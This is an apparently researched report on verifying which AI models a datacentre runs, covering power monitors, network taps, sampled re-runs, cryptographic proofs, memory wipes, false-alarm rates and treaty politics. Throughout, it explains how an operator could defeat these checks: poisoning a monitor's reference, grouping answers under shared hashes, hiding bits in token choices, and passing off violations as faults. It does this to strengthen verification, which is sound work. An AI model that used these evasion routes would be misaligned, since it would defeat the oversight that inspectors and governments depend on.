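The monitor also depends on its reference, the recordings that define normal work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle period, which inspectors would notice at once. A corrupt reference was more dangerous because it could make the monitor miss training without any visible sign of a fault. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The monitor then missed all of the best-hidden training and raised no extra alarms. Testing the monitor with ordinary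 training would not reveal the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training. Inspectors would need a test that resembled the declared work as closely as the hidden job did.

An honest mistake could have the same effect. In one configuration, the monitor's model had been trained only on token generation, while the recordings used to set its threshold also included idle time. The unfamiliar idle windows pushed the threshold up, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms. References also become outdated, and with one recorded on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of token generation from other days. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and repeat them whenever the operator declared a new kind of job.

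### Telling one served model from another

Kimpson's experiment distinguished training from inference, and B does inference. The chip ran only one small model, with 168 million parameters, so the experiment did not test a second model answering requests in the first one's place or between its jobs.

Some of the results are still encouraging. The check flags anything unlike the declaration, so inspectors don't need to know what B is. Its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it flagged every window of prompt reading when Kimpson left that out of the reference. But prompt reading and token generation load a chip differently, because arithmetic limits the speed of the first and memory bandwidth limits the speed of the second, whereas B generating tokens would load the chip much as A does.

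In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) also try to detect training at whole sites, by looking for the regular rhythm of training steps in simulated power records. A model that answers customers has no such steps.

The closest evidence comes from research on spying. *Energon* (2025) recorded GPU power while different language models ran, and found a distinct pattern for each. The patterns depended on the model's size, including its number of layers, so inspectors might notice if B were much larger or smaller than A. However, the models were known, and nobody was trying to disguise them. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, it has the same layers and does the same sequence of calculations on different numbers. I know of no published test in which power or current measurements revealed such a copy.

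### How much hidden information the answers can carry

Inspectors could leave the chips alone and limit how useful B's work is outside the building. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to do this. As in Cankaya's plan, a device records commitments to all the traffic, and inspectors audit random outputs. The operator then has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts those outputs well. The better it predicts each token, the less hidden information the outputs can carry.

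The limit follows from a standard measure of surprise. If a re-run of A assigns the recorded token probability p, the token carries log₂(1/p) unexplained bits. For example, a token with probability 1 carries none, and a token with probability 1/2 carries one bit.

Now suppose the operator wants to send one of 2ᴹ equally likely messages by altering A's answers. Each message needs its own version of the output. The probabilities that the re-run gives to all these versions can't add up to more than 1, so the versions must carry at least M unexplained bits on average. A hidden message therefore can't be longer, on average, than the unexplained information in the text that carries it. With u unexplained bits per token and n tokens per second:

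hidden bits per second ≤ u × n

At full output, the hypothetical site sends 15 million tokens per second. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each can carry up to 17.6 bits, so unchecked answers could hide 264 million bits per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports cutting the information that an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% for a model with 30 billion parameters. If the site achieved 0.5%, u would be 0.088:

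0.088 × 15,000,000 ≈ 1.3 million bits per second, or about 14 gigabytes a day

This is a useful limit on theft. Stealing the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take 57 days with the check, compared with about 7 hours without it. Stealing a training set of a trillion tokens would take five months with the check. But the limit loosens as chips get faster, and at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, someone could steal the same weights in less than nine days.

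Text answers are much smaller. An answer of 1,000 tokens contains at most 17,600 bits, which the site could hide in about 13 milliseconds of traffic. B's 2% share of the chips would produce about 300,000 tokens per second, and a quarter of them would fit within the limit. If the operator could compress B's text to 4.4 bits per token, all of them would fit. To block even one 1,000-token answer a day, inspectors would have to reduce the unexplained information to about one bit per 74 million tokens. Exact re-runs might come close to that for the answers inspectors check, but the operator could put the whole message into a few answers they don't check.

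The calculation also covers only the choice of tokens. Packet headers and timing need separate treatment, such as the gateway Cankaya and colleagues designed. Information can also leave by physical routes other than the cables, and inspectors would need to limit those too.

The formula does not apply to results that stay inside the site, such as training data for the operator's next model. These results require no hidden message, and u could be zero. A full wipe would destroy them if it came before the operator had used them. Otherwise, the limit would matter only when the operator tried to move the new model to another site. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take the same 57 days to get out.

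## How much cheating would random checks miss, and what would an alarm prove?

At full output, the hypothetical site could send about 1.3 billion 1,000-token answers a day. Re-running all of them would take another sizable data center, and proving them would take far more computing power. Inspectors therefore have to check a random sample and judge the rest of the log from it.

### Three divided by the share

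Suppose a share p of the records is false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − p, and n records picked independently are all true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one false record is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching one, (1 − p)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

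n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The first, second and last columns of the table come from Cankaya. The third uses the same formula for a 2% share.

| Random checks, all clean | False share ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of catching a 2% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 87% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99.8% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | Almost 100% | 63% |
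| 3,000 | 0.10% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

"95% confidence" means that if more than 0.99% of the records were false, 300 random checks would all come back clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the site is honest.

The formula does not depend on the size of the site. If 2% of the records are false, each random pick has a 2% chance of hitting one, whether the log has a million entries or a trillion. The formula assumes inspectors may draw the same record twice. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks on the steps of an AI computation, gives the exact version for draws without repeats. In its example, 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the checker examines 10. Both formulas give about a 65% chance of catching at least one false block.

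Checking a large site therefore takes relatively few GPUs. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 more GPUs could prove about 11,000 of those answers daily, or one in 1.6 million. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could rule out a share of false answers above 0.028%. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects the same assurance to take about ten times as many GPUs. With FlashProve, one H100 could produce enough proofs in a day to rule out a share above 0.032%.

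### Model B inside and outside the log

Suppose B answers some of the requests addressed to A, and its answers take about as much computation as A's. Then about 2% of the log is false. Thirty-five good checks have about a 50% chance of finding one of B's answers, 150 have a 95% chance, and 300 have a 99.8% chance.

The checks can be spread over time. Ten checks a day would have an 18% chance of catching B on any one day, but a 99.8% chance over a month of daily use. Cankaya adds that penalties have to come soon enough to deter, and B might do what the operator wanted before a slow audit found it.

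B's share of the answers may be smaller than its share of the chip time. If B needs ten times as much computation per answer as A, 2% of the chip time produces only about 0.2% of the answers. Three hundred checks would then have about a 45% chance of finding at least one of B's answers. Inspectors would need about 1,500 checks for a 95% chance, which is still a small number for a site of this size.

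If B instead runs between A's jobs and the operator logs none of that work, p is zero, and the chance of detection is zero for any n. Inspectors can restore the 2% share for answers that leave the pod by sampling from hashes recorded by a network tap rather than from the operator's list.

Inspectors could also sample chip time. B runs for 29 minutes a day, or 2% of each chip's day, so a surprise look at a random chip at a random moment would have a 2% chance of finding B running. Three hundred such looks would be as good as 300 re-runs. But each look has to show everything the chip is doing at that instant. An attestation report covers only one enclave, and Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone put only weak limits on hidden work.

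### Where the formula stops working

The operator must not be able to predict or influence the choice of records. If inspectors mostly pick entries labeled as answers, for instance, the operator has a reason to label B's answers as something else. A reader commenting on the online version of Cankaya's draft worried more broadly that the operator would have too much say over the sampling rules and over how traffic maps to hashes.

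Grouping answers under shared hashes could make B much harder to detect. Suppose the operator put 50 of B's answers under each hash but gave each of A's answers its own. B would still write 2% of the answers but would account for only 0.04% of the hashes, so a random sample of 300 hashes would have only about a 12% chance of including one of B's. Cankaya wants both sides to agree on a fixed grouping scheme in advance. Inspectors could also pick random bytes of traffic and check the hash that covers each one, which would make hashes covering more data more likely to be checked.

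The operator must also commit to the records before the inspectors choose which ones to check. Hashes prevent later editing, but the operator might claim to have lost the data. If the rules excused 1% of records as disk failures, the operator could hide half of B's answers. In Cankaya's design, a missing record fails the audit, so an honest operator would have to keep spare copies.

The formula also assumes that a check always recognizes a false record. If a check recognizes one only with probability d, inspectors need about 3 ÷ (p × d) checks. Suppose B is a fine-tuned copy of A, and 95% of its answers match what A would have given. Then d is 5%, and inspectors need 3,000 checks instead of 150. If the operator has found a way to pass every re-run, d is zero and clean results are no evidence that the records are true. Inspectors can estimate d by feeding answers from known substitutes into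 the auditing room and counting how many the equipment flags, but only if the substitutes resemble A as closely as B might.

Cankaya recommends making each check small, for example by repeating one pass through the model instead of a whole answer, so that the same computing power allows more checks. This works well for exact re-runs, where a single pass can reveal a mismatch. If inspectors have to tolerate rounding differences, the one token from a single pass is weak evidence, and smaller checks would lower d.

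The formula's most serious limitation is that it counts every false record equally. If B writes one set of weapon instructions among a day's 1.3 billion answers, 10,000 random checks have about a 1 in 130,000 chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance of catching one particular answer, inspectors would have to check 95% of all answers. Even an operator who used B for 100 answers a day for a year would have about a three in four chance of escaping detection by 10,000 daily checks.

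Inspectors can improve these odds if they know where to look. *Trusting What You Cannot See* suggests aiming checks at the likeliest point of attack, such as the input to each training step if the concern is poisoned training data. At the hypothetical site, agreed software could search the stored traffic for dangerous subjects. If it flagged one answer in 10,000, and B's instructions were among them, 10,000 checks on that group would have about an 8% chance of finding them. An operator who knew how the software worked could word requests to avoid being flagged, so inspectors would still need to draw some records from the whole log.

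### False alarms at 10,000 accelerators

In practice, checks sometimes fail honest work too. Suppose 1% of A's genuine answers fail the re-run because of logging mistakes or rounding. In 300 checks, an honest site would average three failures and have at least one 95% of the time, so a single failure would not prove cheating.

Inspectors could count failures instead. In 1,000 checks, the honest site would average 10 failures, and a site where B wrote 2% of the answers would average about 30. If the inspectors raised an alarm at 20 or more, they would wrongly accuse the honest site in about 0.3% of audits and catch the cheating site in about 98%. This takes several times as many checks as an error-free test would, but it is still feasible.

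Sensors that watch every chip all day are harder to manage. Kimpson's current monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. If that rate carried over to the whole site, the inspectors would face:

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,136 false alarms per hour

At the rate seen in the experiment, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. For the site to average one a week, each chip would have to run for an average of 1.68 million hours between false alarms, about 190,000 times as long as in the experiment. The experiment's rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The upper limit for a chip that is serving a model is about 6.3 false alarms an hour, and at that rate 10,000 busy chips would produce 63,000 an hour.

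Suppose the monitor could recognize B, though nobody has shown that it can, and B ran on every chip for one 29-minute turn each day. Inspectors would then get 10,000 true alarms a day along with the 27,000 false ones, so any single alarm would have about a 27% chance of being true. The daily total would be much better evidence, because chance could hardly raise it from 27,000 to 37,000. But inspectors could use the total only if they knew the site's false-alarm rate and knew it was steady.

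### Repeating and combining tests

Kimpson's monitor already raises an alarm only when three windows out of five look suspicious. If the windows were independent and 5% of honest ones looked suspicious, this rule would reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.1%. But the windows overlap, and unusual activity on a chip usually lasts several seconds, so the rule helps less. Kimpson also tried rules ranging from two windows in three to five in five. Each rule caught every hidden episode and raised at most two false alarms during serving and four during idle time on the test day.

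*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* combines evidence over a much longer time. A single test of five minutes of power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would go off about three times a day at an honest site. The researchers instead compare each reading with 5,000 simulated readings from an honest site. If only 1% of these look at least as much like training, the reading gets p = 0.01. They then convert p into a score:

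e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A p of 0.01 gives a score of 5, and a p of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Inspectors multiply the scores as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. At an honest site, the average score is 1, so if the readings are independent, the product has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching 1,000, however long the inspectors watch.

In the simulations, 3 of 2,000 honest days set off an alarm. The best disguise the team found hid training in up to 73% of single readings, but the combined test caught 44% of those runs within an hour and 87% within a day. If inspectors restarted the test every day, an honest site with one meter would have a false alarm about once in two years. An honest site with a separate test of the same quality on each of 10,000 chips would have 10 to 15 false alarms a day.

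Repeating the checks averages out chance errors, but not errors with a lasting cause. The researchers list several kinds of honest work that can resemble training, including servers that only read prompts under steady load and large batches of offline inference. Even an A100's power management produced a rhythm in their measurements whenever the load varied. Such a cause can push every reading at an honest site in the same direction until the site fails the check. Inspectors could list each site's known rhythms, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves. But an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match a rhythm on it.

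Inspectors could also check each alarm with a second, different kind of test. If a memory test wrongly failed one honest chip in 1,000, it would reduce the 27,000 daily false alarms to 27. Inspectors would also miss more cheating, because if each test caught 90% of it, only 81% would fail both. These figures assume that the two tests err independently, but a software update might cause errors in both.

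Cankaya's argument for layering many detection methods depends on a cheater having to evade every layer. Adding layers makes detection more likely, but it also makes false alarms more likely. Five independent tests that each raise a false alarm on 1% of honest days would together produce at least one on about 5% of those days.

### What caused the mismatch

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. Training, training that discards its results, and work unrelated to AI all scored about the same. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration.

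A failed re-run is more specific but can also have an innocent cause, a difficulty Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A mismatched hash may indicate cheating, but a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the evaluation software may have misjudged an unusual case.

A dishonest operator can exploit this doubt. If it can pass off a detected violation as a malfunction, the threat of detection deters it much less. Cankaya also points out that an operator can rehearse an attack in secret on a copy of the inspection equipment. The operator could use those rehearsals to learn which failures look ordinary. Yet if inspectors treated every software bug as a deliberate breach, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning.

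Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system beforehand, learn what usually causes its false alarms, and agree on a series of steps that each require more disclosure. The series should end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft leaves the steps themselves open because they are partly a political question. At the hypothetical site, they might look like this:

1. Both sides re-run the answer on other machines, which would expose a fault in the auditing equipment.
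2. The operator corrects any errors in the logged settings, such as the batch size, and both sides try again.
3. Inspectors check another 1,000 records from the same chips and the same days.
4. A few experts from each side read the disputed text and the records around it.
5. Inspectors examine the servers and question the staff.

Exact re-runs make the second step fairly safe from false excuses. If a different batch size reproduces the recorded answer to the last bit, the operator made a clerical error, since no batch size would make A write a long answer that came from B. The third step would separate an isolated fault from a pattern, because a site where B wrote 2% of the answers should produce about 20 more failures. An honest operator might refuse the fourth step to protect a customer or a trade secret, so the agreement would have to specify in advance what a refusal means.

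A reader who commented on Cankaya's draft doubts that any such procedure can work, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what an investigation can conclude, whoever runs it. An operator could keep its cheating within the normal range of errors and wait for the inspectors to get used to dismissing them. Suppose the share of honest answers that fail a re-run drifts between 0.5% and 1.5% as software changes. When the share is 0.5%, an operator could falsify another 1% of the log and stay within that range. A million checks would measure the total failure rate precisely but would not show how much of it was cheating.

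The reader was mainly concerned with AI agents that would judge whether customers had used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, which will often be debatable. Cankaya points out that it is much clearer whether a model is on the approved list. With exact re-runs, inspectors could also look for the cause of each mismatch instead of comparing totals. The same reader had warned that one software update could silently break exact re-runs across a site, but conceded after Cankaya's reply that this was less of a burden for inference than it had seemed.

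The objection is harder to answer for sensors that look for unlogged work. When a re-run fails, both sides can still examine the prompt, the answer and the weights. But if a current sensor flags a chip for one minute and the operator says it was a maintenance job, the inspectors have a recording of the current but no record of what was in the chip's memory. Unless a tap or a memory test covered the same minute, they may never know whether the chip was running B.

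## What could be installed, how soon, and who would accept it

Most of the equipment described so far does not exist as a finished product. Recent chips can attest to their software, and anyone can buy a network tap. But a government wanting to look for model B would still have to pay for a complete system, test it, and persuade the operator to allow it in the data center.

### What the equipment would cost

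The published cost figures measure different things. Cankaya requires the design to cost no more than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally 1%. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on meeting this limit, but adds that much higher costs would be sensible if they averted a catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add "maybe 0.1–1%" to the cost of each new data center. These figures come from Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*. Engineers can leave room for the equipment in a new building, so adding it to a working site may cost more.

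Colossus 1, the site Cankaya used for comparison, cost about $9.3 billion, or $46,500 for each of its 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would cost about $465 million. Cankaya's upper limit of 10% would allow $46.5 million for verification, and the 1% target would allow $4.65 million. Cankaya estimates that parts for a tap on the outer link would cost less than $50,000, but that taps on the links between accelerators could cost about $7 million, which is over the 1% target.

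Installation could easily cost more than the parts. If technicians had to take each of the site's 40 or so pods out of service for one day, the operator would lose about $4 million, going by Cankaya's sales figure. That is most of the 1% budget. Guards and inspectors would add a yearly cost.

Cryptographic proofs could also fit within the 1% budget if inspectors asked for only a sample. That budget would pay for about 100 extra accelerators. At FlashProve's speed, they could produce 930,000 proofs a day, far more than inspectors would need to catch B at its 2% share. Converting the site to a model that FlashProve can prove would cost more than the accelerators.

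### What fits the chips already in place

AI hardware takes years to order and deliver, so Cankaya rules out any design that needs new chips. The other approaches differ in how much they require of the operator and in what they expose.

| Approach | Works on installed chips? | Main cost | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Only on chips that support it | 1–3% of speed in a test on B200s | On sale for single enclaves, but not for a whole site's history | Hashes and software versions |
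| Taps and re-runs | Yes, except on copper links | Up to 1.5% of the data center for parts | Parts on sale; complete system untested | Text and weights, inside the auditing room |
| Cryptographic proofs | Yes, if the site serves an integer model | 72 times the computing for each request proved | Working software for some models | The prompt and answer, but not the weights |
| Current sensors | Yes | Sensors and repeated recordings of normal work | Tested on one GPU | The rhythm of the site's work |
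| Memory wipes | Yes, with the service stopped | About 3% of chip time if daily, without disks | Tested on small systems | Almost nothing |
| Inspectors inside the company | Yes | Staff | Could start once governments agree | Nearly all of the company's secrets |

Sensors are the easiest to add, because they can sit outside the machines and need no change to the chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, notes that coarse measurements can be an advantage between rival countries. A sensor that reveals little about the work can't leak many secrets, but it may also be unable to tell model B from model A.

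At the workshop, RAND's Mauricio Baker also outlined a proposal that would avoid new equipment by building on timed questions about a machine's memory and proofs that the machine has erased it. Operators might accept this more readily than a foreign device on their cables. But wiping a working server is more disruptive than it sounds, and inspectors still need precise timing.

### What engineers had built by December 2026

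Amodo Design's memory-wipe experiments show how much practical work it takes to turn a protocol into a usable tool. The engineers started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. samdorey reports that they erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of main memory, along with an attached drive. Operating systems normally stop programs from writing directly to physical memory, so the team had to build its program into the core of a stripped-down system, where mistakes crashed the machine.

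The team then measured hashing and writing speeds on a server with H200 GPUs. The team's wipe times for a GB200 are projections from those measurements. Amodo had to correct its first published results because the calculation had left out part of the security requirement. A data center's network switches also contain memory, and the team has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

At a commercial site, the operator would have to shut down the service, start the stripped-down system, run the wipe, answer the inspectors' questions and reinstall everything. If a full wipe took 24 hours, a monthly wipe would take up about 3% of the site's time.

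Amodo is also building the closest thing to a working version of Cankaya's plan. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with DiFR, the method of scoring recorded tokens. One example claim is that a server runs a specific model that has passed certain tests, which is close to what inspectors would need to know about A. The company has separate projects on hashing packets, designing taps and analyzing power use.

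A second pilot focuses on attacks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment for two servers, each with eight H100s, inside a government-funded research institute. While the servers run real work, the system will check claims about where the computing happens, how the operator uses it and which model the chips have loaded.

In Lucid's design, a small security module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs power readings. The processors attest to which model is loaded. A programmable network card restricts traffic and records statistics about it. Another machine in the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the previous one, so nobody can remove one from the middle of the record without detection.

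The institute will attack the system using a plan that Lucid does not see in advance. The testers will try to replace firmware, forge attestation reports, falsify power readings and send data through hidden network channels. Both sides agreed to publish the results, including failures. This test is much harder than those most verification methods have faced, because their designers usually invented the attacks themselves.

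Even a complete success would leave gaps for an operator like the one at the hypothetical site, and Lucid Computing itself says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The company aims to estimate computing from power with an error of at most 10%, which is five times B's share. Sixteen GPUs are also a tiny fraction of a commercial site, and Lucid says nobody has solved the problem of scaling up from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. It says the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure that technicians install each one correctly.

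Several other components work on their own. FlashProve produces real proofs, and Kimpson's current sensor detected hidden training on a real GPU. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles the small random differences between re-runs. But nobody has built Cankaya's auditing room or the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

### How long it would take

A status report by Amodo, which Lucid cites, finds that the basic algorithms have advanced well. It rates four other areas "not on track": the security of the computers that re-run samples, the reporting of results, the correct installation of taps, and the physical security of sites. At the time of the report, researchers had not yet begun attacking a complete re-run system to look for weaknesses.

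These grades help reconcile the few years that Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025, given serious effort, with the weeks or months that Cankaya allows for installation. The longer estimate also covers research and testing, while Cankaya's requirement applies once the design works and factories can supply the parts.

Lucid has given itself 18 months to take a small system from design to published attacks. A government would then have to enlarge the system, order thousands of devices and train people to inspect them. Unless governments commit far more money and staff, a retrofit that rivals could rely on looks closer to two or three years away than a few months. An agreement signed before then might have to begin with the shutdowns that David (in Somerville) expects.

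A less demanding version could start sooner. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Companies want to know whether an insider has tampered with a model, and customers want to know they are using the one outside experts tested. A company could begin with evidence about some of its servers. But the workshop report also says that current enclaves are typically unsuitable for serving the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

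### Secrets, customers and military sites

Operators have reason to fear that inspection equipment will also spy on them. Cankaya responds that the system must not make the site less secure. The inspectors' sensors for radio signals and sound would send only an alarm. The operator could also insist that each inspection team include people of different backgrounds, who would watch one another.

These precautions protect secrets from the inspector, but customers may object to any records at all. In the accounts that Dean and Larsen propose, a company would keep the text of a conversation only if it had not promised the customer "zero data retention". For the other conversations, it would still log the model, the time and the number of tokens. This keeps the promise, but those conversations are an obvious place for an operator to hide B, because inspectors cannot re-run a conversation that nobody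 saved. To check them, inspectors would need an attestation report or a proof made at the time.

Lucid's pilot avoids storing customers' text by committing only to statistics about the traffic. An inspector could learn from these statistics that a server sent more data than its declared jobs should produce. They would reveal much less if model B answered instead of model A and its answers were about the same length.

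Whether the agreement should cover military sites is a harder choice. Cankaya thinks that rules such as a list of permitted models may need checks that can withstand deliberate attack, especially if the rules also cover military systems. Governments would be reluctant to allow a rival's equipment into a classified data center. But if the agreement exempted such sites, an operator working with its government could move B to one of them, where checks at the civilian site would not detect it.

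A government might accept different checks at different sites. For example, it could allow taps and re-runs at commercial sites but only power meters or memory wipes at military ones. Checks at the military sites would then provide weaker evidence, so the parties would have to decide whether to limit the number of chips there.

### Who keeps the list of permitted models

Every method that identifies a model by its hash needs a list of hashes to compare it with. In Cankaya's example of an agreement, developers would commit to each model, including the versions saved during training, by giving its hash to at least one independent body. A model would have to be on the approved list before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it. Approval could require passing a standard set of safety tests.

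Even a list of hashes would contain commercial information. A rival could learn how many versions a company was training and when it expected to release the next one. Whoever controlled the list could also delay a competitor by approving its model slowly.

In Kokotajlo's version, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could verify what those companies were doing. Governments would accept this more easily than a single global regulator, but if a country could add B to its own list of approved models, B would no longer be unauthorized. Inspectors could then confirm that the site ran only approved models while their own government still objected to B. The agreement would therefore need a common standard for approval, or at least a right to challenge an entry.

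### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the dispute as a warning for AI. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and every visit was also a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

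AI inspectors would probably argue less about the number of re-runs. Inside a sealed auditing room, 1,000 re-runs need not expose much more than 300 would, because only short verdicts leave the room. Negotiators would bargain harder over what happens after an alarm, when experts may have to read a customer's text or open a server. Kimpson's rate implied 27,000 false alarms a day for 10,000 chips, far too many to follow up under a quota of three or seven visits a year. Inspectors would have to rule out nearly all of them without entering the building.

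Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows compliance also reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit. He thinks AI makes this worse, because better analysis software would let inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same records. Cankaya's plan to re-examine old traffic with improved software would have both effects, although the operator would keep the readable data and could limit what entered the auditing room.

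The nuclear comparison has limits. Some arms-control agreements rested partly on parity, since each side could destroy the other. Daley points out that a lead in AI might become permanent, which would give the leading country little reason to accept monitoring. His main example is also an agreement to declare large training runs. A small model answering questions would be harder to find, so inspectors would have a harder task even if the political bargain were similar.

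Kokotajlo draws nearly the opposite conclusion from another difference. He argues that advanced AI is far more dangerous to the country that owns it than nuclear weapons are, because the owner may lose control of it, and that this would give the leading country its own reason to slow down. He compares the cooperation he has in mind to that between American and Soviet officials in the Second World War, who stayed in constant contact without fully trusting each other. Both arguments depend on how governments judge the danger, which inspection equipment cannot settle.

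Countries could run a trial before any treaty. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. For AI, two countries could install the same taps on a small cluster and let both sides attack them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the United States and China could do research that both trust. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing involving officials and companies.

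### What governments and companies have agreed to

By December 2026, no law or treaty in force appears to have required a data center to prove which models it ran, though there were many proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, proposed an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. People could keep using current AI systems that were safe, so data centers would stay open and inspectors would have to check which models they served.

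The US and Chinese governments were at a much earlier stage. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the article appeared. Talks about safety could eventually lead to talks about inspections.

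Companies had gone somewhat further. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, and it released FlashProve in November. The commitment did not oblige Anthropic to provide proofs for the answers its customers received, or give a regulator the right to demand them.

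Audited accounts of computing power might be the easiest obligation to introduce. Lifland would ideally like governments to support the auditors. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first add the accounts to the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. The accounts would then move to a channel where false reporting carries real liability, such as financial disclosures. An executive who might be personally liable would have a strong reason to find out whether anyone in the company was running B.

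NVIDIA's location checks are the closest existing thing to a verification tool that governments might require. Governments are interested in them mainly for catching smuggled chips. One way to check a chip's location is to time its signed replies. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. This could help inspectors notice that a chip had left the country, but it couldn't place the chip in a particular building or show which model the chip was running.
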